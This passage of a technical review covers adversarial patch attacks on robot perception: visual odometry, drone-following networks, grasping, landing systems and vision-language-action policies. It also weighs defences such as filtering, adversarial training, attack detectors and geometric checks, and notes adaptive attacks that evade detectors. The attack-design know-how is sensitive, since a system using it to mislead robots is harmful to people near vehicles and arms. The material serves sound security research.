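Tests on recorded images also leave out feedback. *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, 2022) notes that a navigation system would use the estimated route to set the vehicle's heading. A wrong estimate then changes where the vehicle goes, which changes what the camera sees next. In a dataset, the next image is the same whatever the network outputs. On a real robot, the new view might help the estimator recover, or keep the attack working and let the error grow.

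## Physical attacks and their effect on a moving robot

An attacker who prints a pattern instead of changing the pixels directly has little control over how it appears in the camera image. The printer shifts the colours, the lighting changes the contrast, and the pattern's size and shape in the image change as the robot moves. The pattern also has to keep working while the robot acts on the wrong pose estimate. Other parts of the robot may detect the error or limit the damage.

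### Patterns that work from many viewpoints

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) traces physical attacks back to Kurakin and colleagues, who printed altered images, photographed the prints, and found that the photographs still misled an image classifier. Athalye and colleagues did the same with 3D objects. Brown and colleagues designed a patch that caused errors almost anywhere in a scene, and made no attempt to hide it. Later studies attacked networks that, like pose estimators, output numbers instead of classes.

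To make a pattern work from many viewpoints, the attacker optimises it over many simulated views at once. Let $p$ be the pattern, $x$ an image of a scene, and $T$ a random choice of position, size, angle and lighting. The function $\mathrm{place}(x,p,T)$ draws the pattern into the image roughly as a camera would see it, and the attacker looks for the pattern with the largest average error:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\left[E\big(\mathrm{place}(x,p,T)\big)\right]$$

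Because the result is an average, a pattern can score well and still fail from some directions. These failures matter on a moving robot, which may recover during the frames in which the pattern has no effect.

Distance also limits these attacks. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a patch 20 cm wide appears 120 pixels wide at 1 m but only 24 at 5 m. At 5 m it covers a twenty-fifth of the image area it covered at 1 m and loses most of its fine detail, so success at 1 m is weak evidence that an attack would work at 5 m.

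### Printed backgrounds

Ding and colleagues tested printed kaleidoscopic discs as well as rendered ones. They placed 24 objects on discs with a radius of 15 or 20 cm and photographed them with five fixed cameras, 20 to 50 cm away, under normal indoor lighting. Five sets of five images per object give 1,200 pairs of cameras. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each model estimated the rotation between the cameras to within 15 degrees.

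| Model | Ordinary desktop texture | Disc of repeated desktop texture | Optimised disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| MASt3R | 99 | 45 | 6 |
| Ray Diffusion | 79 | 29 | 6 |
| Ray Regression | 79 | 27 | 10 |
| PoseDiffusion | 64 | 19 | 14 |
| RelPose++ | 57 | 30 | 20 |

A 15-degree error in a camera's estimated orientation is large for a robot, because it makes a point 50 cm away appear about 13 cm from its true position.

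The optimisation used only DUSt3R, so the other five rows show transfer to models that the attacker had not accessed. For every model, more than half of the loss came from the symmetry alone. In rendered tests, DUSt3R still got 89 to 97 percent of pairs correct with woven fabric and tile patterns, which repeat but are not arranged around a centre. Cutting the same textures into wedges and arranging them in a disc reduced this to between 45 and 70 percent. The figure was 59 percent for an optimised pattern without the wedges and 22 percent for an optimised disc. A tablecloth with a similar disc pattern might therefore cause some of these errors by accident.

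The optimised disc disrupted pose estimation more when printed than in the rendered scenes, perhaps because it filled more of the image when a camera was 20 cm away. However, no robot acted on these estimates. If an arm carried one camera around the object, its joint angles would also show how far the camera had moved, so the robot could detect that the estimated viewpoint had hardly changed in comparison.

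### Patches and estimated travel

Visual odometry estimates a vehicle's movement from consecutive frames, so a patch at the roadside can affect every frame in which it appears. Nemcovsky tested this by placing patches with universal patterns at fixed positions in simulated and real scenes, taking into account sequences of images and different viewing angles. In both settings the patches severely distorted the predicted distance travelled. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) describe these tests and results in the review of earlier work in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*.

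If a roadside patch stays in view for 20 m and makes the vehicle overestimate each step by 25 percent, the vehicle's position estimate advances by 25 m. The extra 5 m remains after the patch is out of view, until something else corrects it.

Older odometry software is also vulnerable. Feature-based methods follow corners and other distinctive points from frame to frame, often without a neural network. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori placed a patch with moving content in simulated scenes and caused serious deviations in the estimated route. The effect resembles Carlone's example of a large object moving in front of the camera, since the false points are all consistent with one motion. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversary is on the Road*, attacked visual SLAM with a patch designed to be hard to notice.

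### A patch carried by another drone

A fixed patch drops out of view when the robot turns away. Hanfeld and colleagues avoided this by mounting the patch on a second drone. They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a network for very small drones that estimates a person's position and heading from an image of 160 by 96 pixels. The drone's controller uses the estimate to follow the person and keep them in the centre of the picture, so a false estimate directly causes the drone to move incorrectly.

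In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on recorded images, with white-box access to the network. They wanted the network to report a person 1 m ahead and 1 m to one side, wherever the real person was. They optimised both the patch and its position in the image, since the attacking drone can fly to that position. The loss was the distance between the network's output and the attacker's chosen position. Over ten runs with different random starts, their best method's loss was 42 percent lower than that of a simpler method that optimised patch and position together throughout.

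The follow-up study put a different patch on each side of the attacking drone, which turns to show the patch required. Three patches gave clearly better control than one, but five were little better than three. Some false positions were hard to produce, especially those rare in the network's training data, such as a person far above or below the targeted drone.

The small drone runs a version of PULP-Frontnet with rounded weights, so Hanfeld and colleagues also tested patches made for the original network on the rounded one. With random, fixed positions, these patches had a mean loss of 0.401, compared with 0.162 for patches made for the rounded network. Optimising patch and position together reduced the mean losses to 0.052 and 0.046 respectively, so rounding weakened this stronger attack only slightly.

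In the flight tests, the attacker's goal was to make the victim drone follow a smooth curve that went up to half a metre to either side. The victim's average distance from this curve was 0.57 m with only a person in the room, 0.47 m with only the attacking drone, and 0.34 m with both. The standard deviations were between 0.22 and 0.25 m, and the paper does not give the number of repeat flights.

These flights support a weaker claim than the paper's "full control". The flight with both the person and the attacker had the lowest error, but Hanfeld and colleagues explain that in the second half the person drew the victim away from the attacker and, by chance, closer to the curve. The attacker alone reduced the error by only 18 percent. If the curve was roughly a sine wave, a drone hovering at its centre would have averaged about 0.32 m from it, which is better than any of the three results.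 The error figures therefore don't show that the victim was following the curve.

The flights also had no control in which the second drone carried a blank board or a random pattern, so the drone itself may have caused some of the distraction. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the high errors to drag from the printed patch, which kept the attacker from flying fast. The attacker also has to know the victim's position at all times to hold the patch in the right part of the victim's view.

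### Policies with no pose estimate

Many newer robot arms have no separate pose estimator. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the arm's movements. A world action model does the same and also learns to predict how the scene will change. Without an explicit pose, engineers can't compare an estimate with a second measurement, and they have to judge attacks on these models by whether the robot completes its task.

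Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed a square patch 25 cm wide under an object that the robot had to handle. They optimised the patch with white-box access to one model, FastWAM, by pushing the internal values from which FastWAM computes its actions as far as possible from normal. They then used the same patch, unchanged, on four other models. Each model attempted 400 simulated episodes per condition on LIBERO, a benchmark of household manipulation tasks. The simulated patch had no physical substance, so it could interfere only through the images. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for cosine distance, the better known of their two similar distance measures.

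| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.25 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99 | 92.25 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.5 | 50 |
| π0 | 93 | 76.25 | 26 |

The random patch, which serves as a control, accounts for more than half of FastWAM's loss, which means that this model has trouble with any unfamiliar square under the object. For the other four models, it accounts for between 11 and 25 percent, so most of the effect depends on the optimised pattern. The difference is clearest in a group of tasks that Liu and colleagues had not used for the optimisation, where Cosmos Policy completed every task with a random patch and 7 percent with the optimised one.

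The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to the centre of the table, FastWAM completed 78.25 percent of its tasks, more than it completed with a random patch under the object. An attacker therefore needs to know which object the robot will handle and place the patch under it.

Moving the patch also changed which part of the task failed. When Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object in six two-object tasks, the five models completed only 7 of 300 episodes. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The test had no random-patch control. It also probably overstates how well the method would work on unfamiliar tasks, because all six tasks came from the group used to optimise the patch. Liu and colleagues report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper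 gives no success rates for those trials.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made patches that look like ordinary pictures and tried to force the robot into an action the attacker chose, such as stopping. In simulation, the OpenVLA model failed 23.5 percent of its tasks with no patch, 39.5 percent with an ordinary picture and 100 percent with a white-box patch. A black-box attacker who saw only the robot's chosen actions caused 86 percent of tasks to fail, or 79.3 percent with a patch made on a model trained on real-world data. The default black-box search takes about 205,000 queries per patch, so it is practical only for someone who can run a copy of the model or query it freely.

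Han and colleagues also tested a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back, which is good evidence that the patch caused the stop. But they compared the patch only with no patch, and ordinary pictures also caused failures in simulation, so the real-robot test doesn't separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from that of an unexpected object.

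### From a wrong estimate to a wrong movement

Feedback can correct some errors and make others worse. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) describes a simple case in a flight simulator, where a network estimates the position of a landing pad relative to a drone, and software sends a velocity command that moves the drone towards it. Let $x$ be the drone's true sideways offset from the pad, and suppose the commanded velocity is $-k$ times the estimated offset. An attack might add a constant error $b$ to the estimate, or it might make the network report the same offset $c$ wherever the drone is:

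$$\dot x=-k(x+b)\ \Rightarrow\ x\to -b \qquad\qquad \dot x=-kc\ \Rightarrow\ x(t)=x(0)-kct$$

With a constant error of 40 cm, the drone settles 40 cm from the centre of the pad, but if the network always reports the same non-zero offset, the drone never settles. If $k$ is 0.5 per second and the reported offset is 1 m, the drone moves at 0.5 m per second and travels 5 m in ten seconds. A patch on the ground can't easily sustain this effect, because the drone soon flies out of view of it, but a patch on another drone can move along with the drone under attack. The same calculation applies to a drone that follows a person, with the person in place of the pad.

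#### Grasping

Some arms compute a pose from a single image and then move without taking another. One bad image is then enough for an attack, and the full pose error carries over into the motion. An arm that keeps updating its estimate uses images taken from new positions as it approaches the object, so the attack has to work from all of them.

Even then, the attack may not make the grasp fail. In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) discuss an earlier attack by Alharthi and Brandão on networks that score possible grasps. Changing a single pixel, or placing a barely visible ball in the scene, lowered the predicted quality. Wang and colleagues object that the score does not reliably show whether a grasp will work, and give an example in which a highly rated grasp failed and a poorly rated one succeeded. A robot that wrongly rejects one good grasp might also choose another and lose only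 a little time.

AdvGrasp, by Wang and colleagues, slightly deforms the object instead of altering the image, so that gravity twists the object more in the gripper or the fingers hold it less securely. In simulation with a two-finger gripper, the force needed to lift a 1 kg object rose for 14 of 20 objects and fell for the other six. It rose from 16.2 to 32.0 newtons for a soup can but fell from 29.2 to 14.6 for a toy aeroplane. Wang and colleagues also 3D-printed two of the objects and weighted them to 1 kg. A real gripper lifted both originals but dropped both deformed versions at the same force. PointNetGPD, a network that scores grasps, often failed to detect the problem. AdvGrasp doesn't test pose estimation, but it shows that a network's output can err in either direction about the physical result.

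#### Landing an aircraft

In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), an aircraft that lands automatically using runway keypoints must stay inside a series of rectangular regions that shrink towards the runway. A position error that is harmless early in the approach can therefore put the aircraft outside its region near the end, when there is also less time to correct it.

The direction of the error also matters. On a typical 3-degree approach, the planned height drops by about 5 m for every 100 m of forward travel. If the system estimates its height correctly but places the runway 100 m too far away, it aims about 5 m too high. If it places the runway 100 m too close, it aims about 5 m too low, which is more dangerous. By the same calculation, the 700 m bound that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues computed for error along the flight path corresponds to about 37 m in height. That is similar to their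 bounds for vertical and sideways errors, so the large distance error does less harm than its size suggests.

#### Docking a spacecraft

A spacecraft that docks using a camera has to slow down as it gets closer. Suppose its speed is proportional to the estimated distance, at 2 cm per second for each metre. If the estimate is always 5 percent too large, as in the earlier example of keypoints placed too close together, the craft approaches 5 percent too fast but still slows towards zero. If the estimate is always 1 m too large, the craft hits the target at 2 cm per second. An attacker would need to get a pattern onto the target or gain access to the images, so glare and deep shadow are more likely than a patch to cause such an error.

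### Ordinary failures and recorded incidents

Pose estimators also fail without an attack. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023), Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues connected a camera-based landing system to a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58 and used a search tool to look for conditions in which the system broke its landing requirements. The search resembles an attack because it deliberately looks for bad cases, but the system might meet these conditions by chance. In *Learning Pose Estimation for UAV Autonomous Navigation and Landing* (2019), a simulated drone estimated its position badly during take-off because its network had little training data from that area.

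The difference matters for estimating risk. If an estimator fails on one image in 10,000 during ordinary operation, an attacker can still look for the one bad case and reproduce it. Some of the experiments fall between the two categories. A disc of repeated desktop texture and a random square under an object both caused many failures, although nobody had optimised either pattern.

Hanfeld, Ding, Wang, Liu, Han and their colleagues all attacked their own robots, cameras or simulators. Their experiments are evidence of what an attack can do under chosen conditions, but they include no deliberate attack on a robot in commercial service and give no basis for estimating how often such attacks happen. Incident reports might not settle that question either. After a collision or a failed landing, an investigator would need the stored images, and ideally the pattern itself, to tell an attack from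 glare, a blocked view or an unfamiliar scene. A robot that keeps only its estimated poses would leave almost no evidence for distinguishing these causes.

### What can stop the error from causing harm

#### Filtering over time

A simple filter combines each new estimate with the previous ones. If it gives the new estimate a weight of 10 percent, a single error of 30 cm moves the filtered position by only 3 cm. If the error persists, the filtered position takes on a share $1-0.9^n$ of it after $n$ frames, which reaches 90 percent after 22 frames, or about 0.7 seconds at 30 frames per second. Filtering therefore works well against brief errors but poorly against a patch that stays in view. A lower weight delays the attack's effect but slows the robot's response to real movement.

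#### A second sensor

The simulated drone that misjudged its position during take-off also had inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. These helped it recover an accurate position and land on the intended target. However, this was an ordinary failure that no attacker was trying to prolong. Inertial sensors can show that a sudden jump in estimated position did not really happen, but their own errors grow with time. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² adds up to a position error of 2.5 m after ten seconds, so they can't replace the camera for long.

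The second measurement also has to be independent. Two cameras that see the same patch may make the same mistake, and a second network using the same image may be vulnerable to the same pattern. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, warn that combining sensors can amplify an adversarial error, and so can the robot's route-planning software. This could happen, for example, if the system relies most on the camera and uses it to recalibrate the other sensors.

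Some landing systems check whether the measurements behind the camera's pose estimate are consistent with each other. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an overview of data and methods for automatic landing, describes a system by Valentin and colleagues that uses a method from satellite navigation to find measurements that don't fit the rest. This can catch one misplaced runway corner, but not errors that are all consistent with the same false pose.

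#### Force limits and protective stops

An arm can limit the force it applies without knowing where the object is. Suppose a stiffly controlled arm pushes with 5 newtons for every millimetre that a rigid surface keeps it from its target position. A pose error of 20 mm would then produce 100 newtons. With a limit of 50 newtons, the arm would stop pushing after 10 mm. The limit acts only after contact, so it reduces the harm but does not prevent the collision. At high speed, the arm's momentum can cause an impact before the controller reacts.

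Robot safety standards define a protective stop, which halts the robot when a limit is crossed, for instance when a person comes too close. If a separate safety scanner measures the distance to the person, a patch that misleads the pose estimator does not affect that measurement. If the camera used for pose estimation must also detect the person, one patch might defeat both functions.

Standing still is usually safe for an arm on a fixed base. The frozen Franka arm failed its task but put nothing at risk except the bread. A drone can't switch off its motors in flight, and it needs a reliable position estimate to hold its position. An aircraft on final approach has to climb away and try again, which works only if something other than the corrupted estimate warns the crew or the autopilot early enough.

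## Empirical defences and the limits of testing

Filters, second sensors and force limits act after the network has produced a wrong pose. Engineers can also try to prevent the error by training the network differently, or by cleaning and checking its input while the robot runs. These defences are called empirical because tests have shown that they reduce the damage from particular attacks, but nobody has proved that they work against others. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists classification, object detection, tracking and segmentation as the tasks that visual defences protect, but not pose estimation. Some of the best measurements of these defences come from related tasks, such as estimating the distance to a car.

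### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its full form it looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L_\theta(x',y)\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $L_\theta$ is the training loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which nobody can solve exactly for a large network. In practice, engineers run an attack such as PGD and train on the images it finds, so the network learns to resist that attack and perhaps similar ones.

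*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and the attacks changed the part of the image that shows this car. The table gives the average error in metres, and a positive error means the car seemed farther away than it was. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically.

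| Defence | Auto-PGD, car within 20 m | Auto-PGD, car at 60–80 m | Random noise, car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Training on random noise | 7.43 | 7.01 | not reported |
| Training on four mixed attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | −43.04 |
| Median blur | 25.57 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 | 0.94 | −2.57 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.04 | −21.25 | −24.18 |
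| Cleaning with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 | −5.27 |

Training on mixed attacks reduced the error at close range from 34.45 to 5.84 m, and training on random noise alone did almost as well, reducing it to 7.43 m. This is probably because Chen and colleagues tested on stored attacked images instead of computing new attacks on each retrained network. Retraining changes the weights, so a perturbation fitted to the old weights loses much of its effect. The result is therefore little evidence of how the retrained networks would perform against an attacker who computes new perturbations for them.

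The error of −43.04 m is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues blame it on training that favours nearby cars over distant ones, but at the same distance, the same network's average error was under 1.5 m for all three optimised attacks. Only random noise, the weakest of the four attacks, caused the large error. These averages combine positive and negative errors, which can cancel out, so a small average doesn't guarantee that each estimate was good.

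*DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports a similar test on systems that locate a vehicle by matching laser scans. After the systems trained on 1,000 attacked samples, their share of successful matches returned almost to its level before the attack. The paper recommends the method for practical use, but the training and the test used the same attack, which hides regions of the scan.

Training can also address why keypoint networks' predictions jump. In *Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that the usual training target, a round blob, gives neighbouring cells almost the same score, so a tiny change can shift which cell scores highest. They used a sharper target, whose value drops from 1 to 0.7 one cell away from the keypoint, and added a layer that discourages multiple peaks. A loss term also penalises differences between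 the predictions for a clean image and a disturbed copy, with extra weight on the highest-scoring cell.

If no score changes by more than $\delta$, the highest-scoring cell stays the highest as long as it leads the runner-up by more than $2\delta$. The new training increases this lead and tries to keep $\delta$ small, but it doesn't limit the $\delta$ that an attacker can cause. The disturbances in this study were blur, snow, JPEG compression and twelve other ordinary image faults, so the method mainly protects against accidental disturbances.

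### Cleaning the image

Blurring an image or reducing its number of brightness levels can erase a faint perturbation. In the OpenPilot tests, both methods generally helped only a little at close range, where the car fills more of the image and the attacker can change more pixels, although reducing the brightness levels raised the error under a single-step attack from 18.34 to 19.47 m. Random resizing and padding worked much better at close range but underestimated the distance to faraway cars by more than 20 m, even when the only disturbance was random noise.

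A more elaborate way to clean an attacked image is to use a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images and can replace the attacked image with a similar one that looks natural. In the OpenPilot tests, this reduced the close-range error to 4.98 m but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car moving at 25 m per second travels 25 to 50 m. The simpler methods took about 20 milliseconds.

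Faster diffusion models might not solve the problem. *NADD* (2026) reports 44.23 percent accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, and describes this as a record for both diffusion cleaning and adversarial training. Even so, the defended network misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

### Detecting an attack on a spacecraft

A detector warns the rest of the system that the pose may be wrong, without altering the image. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for a spacecraft approaching a satellite. The pose network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from an image without using keypoints. On unaltered synthetic images, its average errors were 0.49 m and 0.68 degrees.

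The attacks on the network used the single-step fast gradient sign method. In a simulated approach, the spacecraft used the pose estimates to fly from 60 m away to a point 10 m from the satellite, with a tolerance of 1 m. At three of the five lower attack strengths, every attack that lasted 15 or 20 frames and began within 30 m made the spacecraft miss this point.

The detector uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each internal feature of the network contributed to an output. The pose network has nine outputs and 1,000 features in the layer the detector monitors, so each frame yields 9,000 values. A second network uses these values to classify the frame as clean or attacked. Wang and colleagues trained it on 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples.

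They report an average accuracy of 99.21 percent on synthetic images and 96.29 percent on photographs of a scale model in a laboratory. These figures are the share of all frames, clean and attacked, that the detector classified correctly, not the share of attacks it caught. The figures match the averages for only the three weakest attack strengths, while the averages over all five would be 99.5 and 97.8 percent.

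At the weakest attack strength, the detector was 90.44 percent accurate on the laboratory images. If each clean frame had a 20 percent chance of starting a ten-frame attack, as the description suggests, about 70 percent of the frames were attacked. The detector might then have missed 13 percent of the attacked frames, raised false alarms on a third of the clean ones, or made some of both errors. These errors have very different consequences for a spacecraft, because a missed attack can cause a collision and a false alarm can abort a good approach.

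The simulated attacker did not know about the detector. The attack used only the gradient of the pose network's loss, and the detector had learned from the same attack at the same five strengths. An attacker who knew about it would look for an image that causes a large pose error without raising the alarm. If $D(x')$ is the detector's alarm score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden, this means solving

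$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x'\in S(x)}\left[E(x')-\lambda D(x')\right]$$

Wang and colleagues did not test such an attack or a multi-step one. Shah and colleagues found single-step attacks surprisingly ineffective against human pose networks, so a single-step attack is a weak test even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

Even a good attack detector may reduce a robot's average position error much more than its largest error. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that find their position by comparing the camera image with stored pictures of known places. The study simulated detectors with chosen error rates and let the robot change its speed when it detected too many attacks. One recognition system had a mean error of 1.44 m on a university campus. A detector that caught 75 percent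 of attacks and raised false alarms on 25 percent of clean frames reduced this to 0.57 m, and one with rates of 95 and 5 percent reduced it to 0.35 m. The largest error was 81.59 m in all three cases. Across all six combinations of system and location, the best detector reduced the largest error by at most 8 percent.

The simulated detectors also missed attacks at random, whereas a real attacker could look for the kind of attack the detector misses and use it every time.

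### Checking the pose against geometry and depth

In a runway landing system, software can check whether the detected corners fit the known shape of the runway. Valentin and colleagues use a network that predicts each corner coordinate and its uncertainty $\sigma$. They fit a pose to these predictions, divide each remaining error by its $\sigma$, and add up the squares. For four corners and a full pose, this sum should follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which exceeds 9.2 in only 1 percent of cases. To test the check, they shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m in their predictions, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones.

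The test simulates a serious error, but not an attacker who tries to pass the check. Such an attacker could move all the corners to fit one false pose. They might also manipulate the reported uncertainty, because it comes from the same network and image. An error of 10 pixels with a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel scores 100 and fails. If an attack also raises $\sigma$ to 4 pixels, the score drops to 6.25 and passes. Limiting $\sigma$ would make this harder, but it would also reject some unaltered images taken in poor visibility.

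The number of keypoints also limits the check. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues show that finding the six numbers of a pose takes at least three good keypoints, so with four corners the software can allow for only one bad keypoint. They also assume that keypoints fail independently, since nobody has measured how often such networks misplace them. That assumption might be reasonable for some accidental faults, but a perturbation of the whole image can move all four corners together.

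Adding a depth camera gives the system more data to compare, but it also gives the attacker another input to manipulate. To steer a robot's gripper away from people's hands, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, optimised a colour patch and a depth patch together against networks that choose where the robot should grasp. They found the networks more sensitive to depth than to colour, and had to rebalance the two gradients so that the colour patch contributed enough. An attacker could use the same method. Sensor fusion is therefore a stronger defence when the attacker can reach only one of the sensors.

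### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences for image classifiers worked until somebody designed an attack for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. It broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues) broke thirteen more, although their designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

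Rounding pixel values as a defence has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a simple gradient attack gets stuck. Adversarial images still exist, and the attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding step when calculating the gradient. If a defence changes the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

More recent work on robot vision shows the same weakness. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) describes a network that cleans images before a tracker uses them to follow an object. One attack reduced the tracker's success score to 0.324, and the defence raised it to 0.559. When the attack took the defence into account, the score was only 0.403, a loss of two-thirds of the defence's benefit. Another attack gained nothing from taking the defence into account. *Detection Defenses* (2023) uses its subtitle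 to call detecting patches "an empty promise" as a defence against those that disrupt the estimated motion of pixels between frames.

Unlike an image classifier, a robot can move and look again. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) trained a system to choose new viewpoints when identifying objects with adversarial patches. Defences that used a single view became much less effective when the attack targeted the classifier and the defence together, while the moving system was the most robust. This is promising for an arm that carries its own camera, although the task was identifying objects, not estimating their pose.

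### Why a failed attack sets no limit

An attack gives only a lower bound on the largest possible error $M(x)$, and the same is true of any $n$ tests on images $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$ from the perturbation set:

$$\max_{i\le n}E(x'_i)\ \le\ M(x)$$

More tests can raise the largest error found, but they put no upper limit on the largest possible error unless the testers also know something about how the error behaves between the tested images. For the same reason, the share of test images that survive every known attack can be higher than the share that is truly robust, while a verified rate can be lower.

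In the spacecraft study, Wang and colleagues tried ten combinations of starting distance and duration at attack strengths of 0.05 and 0.1. The spacecraft missed its target in eight of them at 0.05 but in only two at 0.1. Yet every image an attacker may use at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1, so the worst possible outcome at 0.1 must be at least as bad. The larger single step evidently overshot the most harmful images, and anyone who had tested only at 0.1 would have thought the system much safer than it was.

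Random testing can bound the probability of failure. If each random trial fails with probability $p$, 100 trials all pass with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.03, so 100 passes in a row put the failure rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million passes in a row. The bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled from.

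Random testing doesn't measure how a system performs when an attacker chooses the worst case. For example, a landing system might work at every camera roll angle from −15 to 15 degrees except for a band 0.1 degrees wide. A test of 100 random angles would have about a 72 percent chance of missing this band, but an attacker who knew the band and could set the angle would make the system fail every time. Random and chosen changes to individual pixels can also have very different effects. In the OpenPilot tests at close range, random noise caused an average error of 0.30 m, while the Auto-PGD attack caused an average error of 34.45 m.

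### Searching for the worst roll angle

Theau and Ducoffe of Airbus compared three ways of looking for the worst case in a runway landing system. The YOLOv8-Pose network finds possible runways in the image and marks four corners on each. The software keeps the detection with the highest confidence and uses PnP to calculate the aircraft's position. Theau and Ducoffe rotated the images to simulate camera roll and, in some tests, also changed the contrast. Roll doesn't change the aircraft's position, so a perfect system would give the same position at every angle. They counted a position error above 1,000 m as a failure.

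Their gradient attack was a version of Auto-PGD that adjusted the roll angle and contrast instead of individual pixels. It used the differentiable version of PnP. On 1,000 images with corners from the network, differentiable PnP had a median position error of 238 m, compared with 201 m for ordinary PnP. They conclude that the two are similar enough that the replacement does not explain the attack's later failures, although it did produce more extreme errors.

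The gradient attack did no better than random search when it varied roll alone, and did worse when it varied roll and contrast together. The error rises and falls many times as the roll angle changes, so an attack that follows the gradient stops at the nearest peak.

The third method, GeoRobust, searches the whole range without gradients. It builds on the DIRECT algorithm, which divides the range into boxes and measures the error at the centre of each. DIRECT then subdivides the most promising boxes, which either have a high error at the centre or are large and still mostly unexplored. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of roll angles. With roll up to 10 degrees either way and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the gradient attack's median error levelled off at around 500 m, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 m within two seconds of computing per image.

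The system tolerated less roll near the runway. Within 2,600 m, GeoRobust could make it fail on 90 percent of the images with a roll range of about 15 degrees. Farther away, the same failure rate required about 30 degrees, which commercial aircraft rarely exceed.

The main tests used 100 images, so a survival rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The median error was about 200 m before any perturbation, a fifth of the failure limit. Even with perfectly placed corners, the median error was 70 m. Theau and Ducoffe also filled the empty corners of the rotated images with mirrored scenery, which a real camera would not capture.

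When the network found no runway, the error was recorded as 5,000 m. The failure counts therefore combine missing positions with wrong ones, although a missing position is safer because the autopilot can detect it. The fixed penalty may also have weakened the gradient attack, since a constant has a gradient of zero and so provides no information about how to make the runway disappear.

Theau and Ducoffe also report that GeoRobust discarded more than 80 percent of the search range within ten iterations, and they call the discarded regions mathematically safe. This would be justified if they knew how fast the error can change. Suppose it changes by at most 50 m per degree of roll. If testers measured the error at −10, 0 and 10 degrees, every angle between −15 and 15 would be within 5 degrees of a measurement. If the largest measured error were 600 m, the error could not exceed $600+5\times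 50=850$ m anywhere in that range, which would certify that it stays within the 1,000 m limit. If the error could change by 100 m per degree, the bound would be 1,100 m, and the measurements would not establish whether the error stays within the limit.

DIRECT is not given this rate. It assumes only that some limit exists, and it keeps a box if the box would be the most promising one for at least one possible rate. If two boxes of equal size have errors of 600 and 500 m at their centres, the standard algorithm temporarily sets the second aside, although the highest error might be inside it. A search that ran forever would eventually return to that box and approach the true maximum. After ten iterations, or any other finite number, there is no guarantee that the worst angle is in the remaining 20 percent.

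The assumption that a limit exists may also be false. Theau and Ducoffe list three conditions for a limit: the software must keep selecting the same detection, the corner positions must change smoothly, and the points must stay far from any arrangement that makes the PnP solution unstable. If the software stops detecting the runway, the first condition fails and the recorded error jumps to 5,000 m.

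### The case for testing

Testing still has some advantages over proof. A test needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it works on a full-size network together with the image cropping, PnP and filtering around it. Valentin and colleagues note that formal verification often requires strong assumptions and is difficult to apply to large, complex problems. They also note that searching for failures was an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system.

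Testers can also use changes that nobody knows how to describe mathematically, whereas verification requires an exact perturbation set. For example, testers can put a toy in front of the camera, print a patch or wait for low sun on a wet runway.

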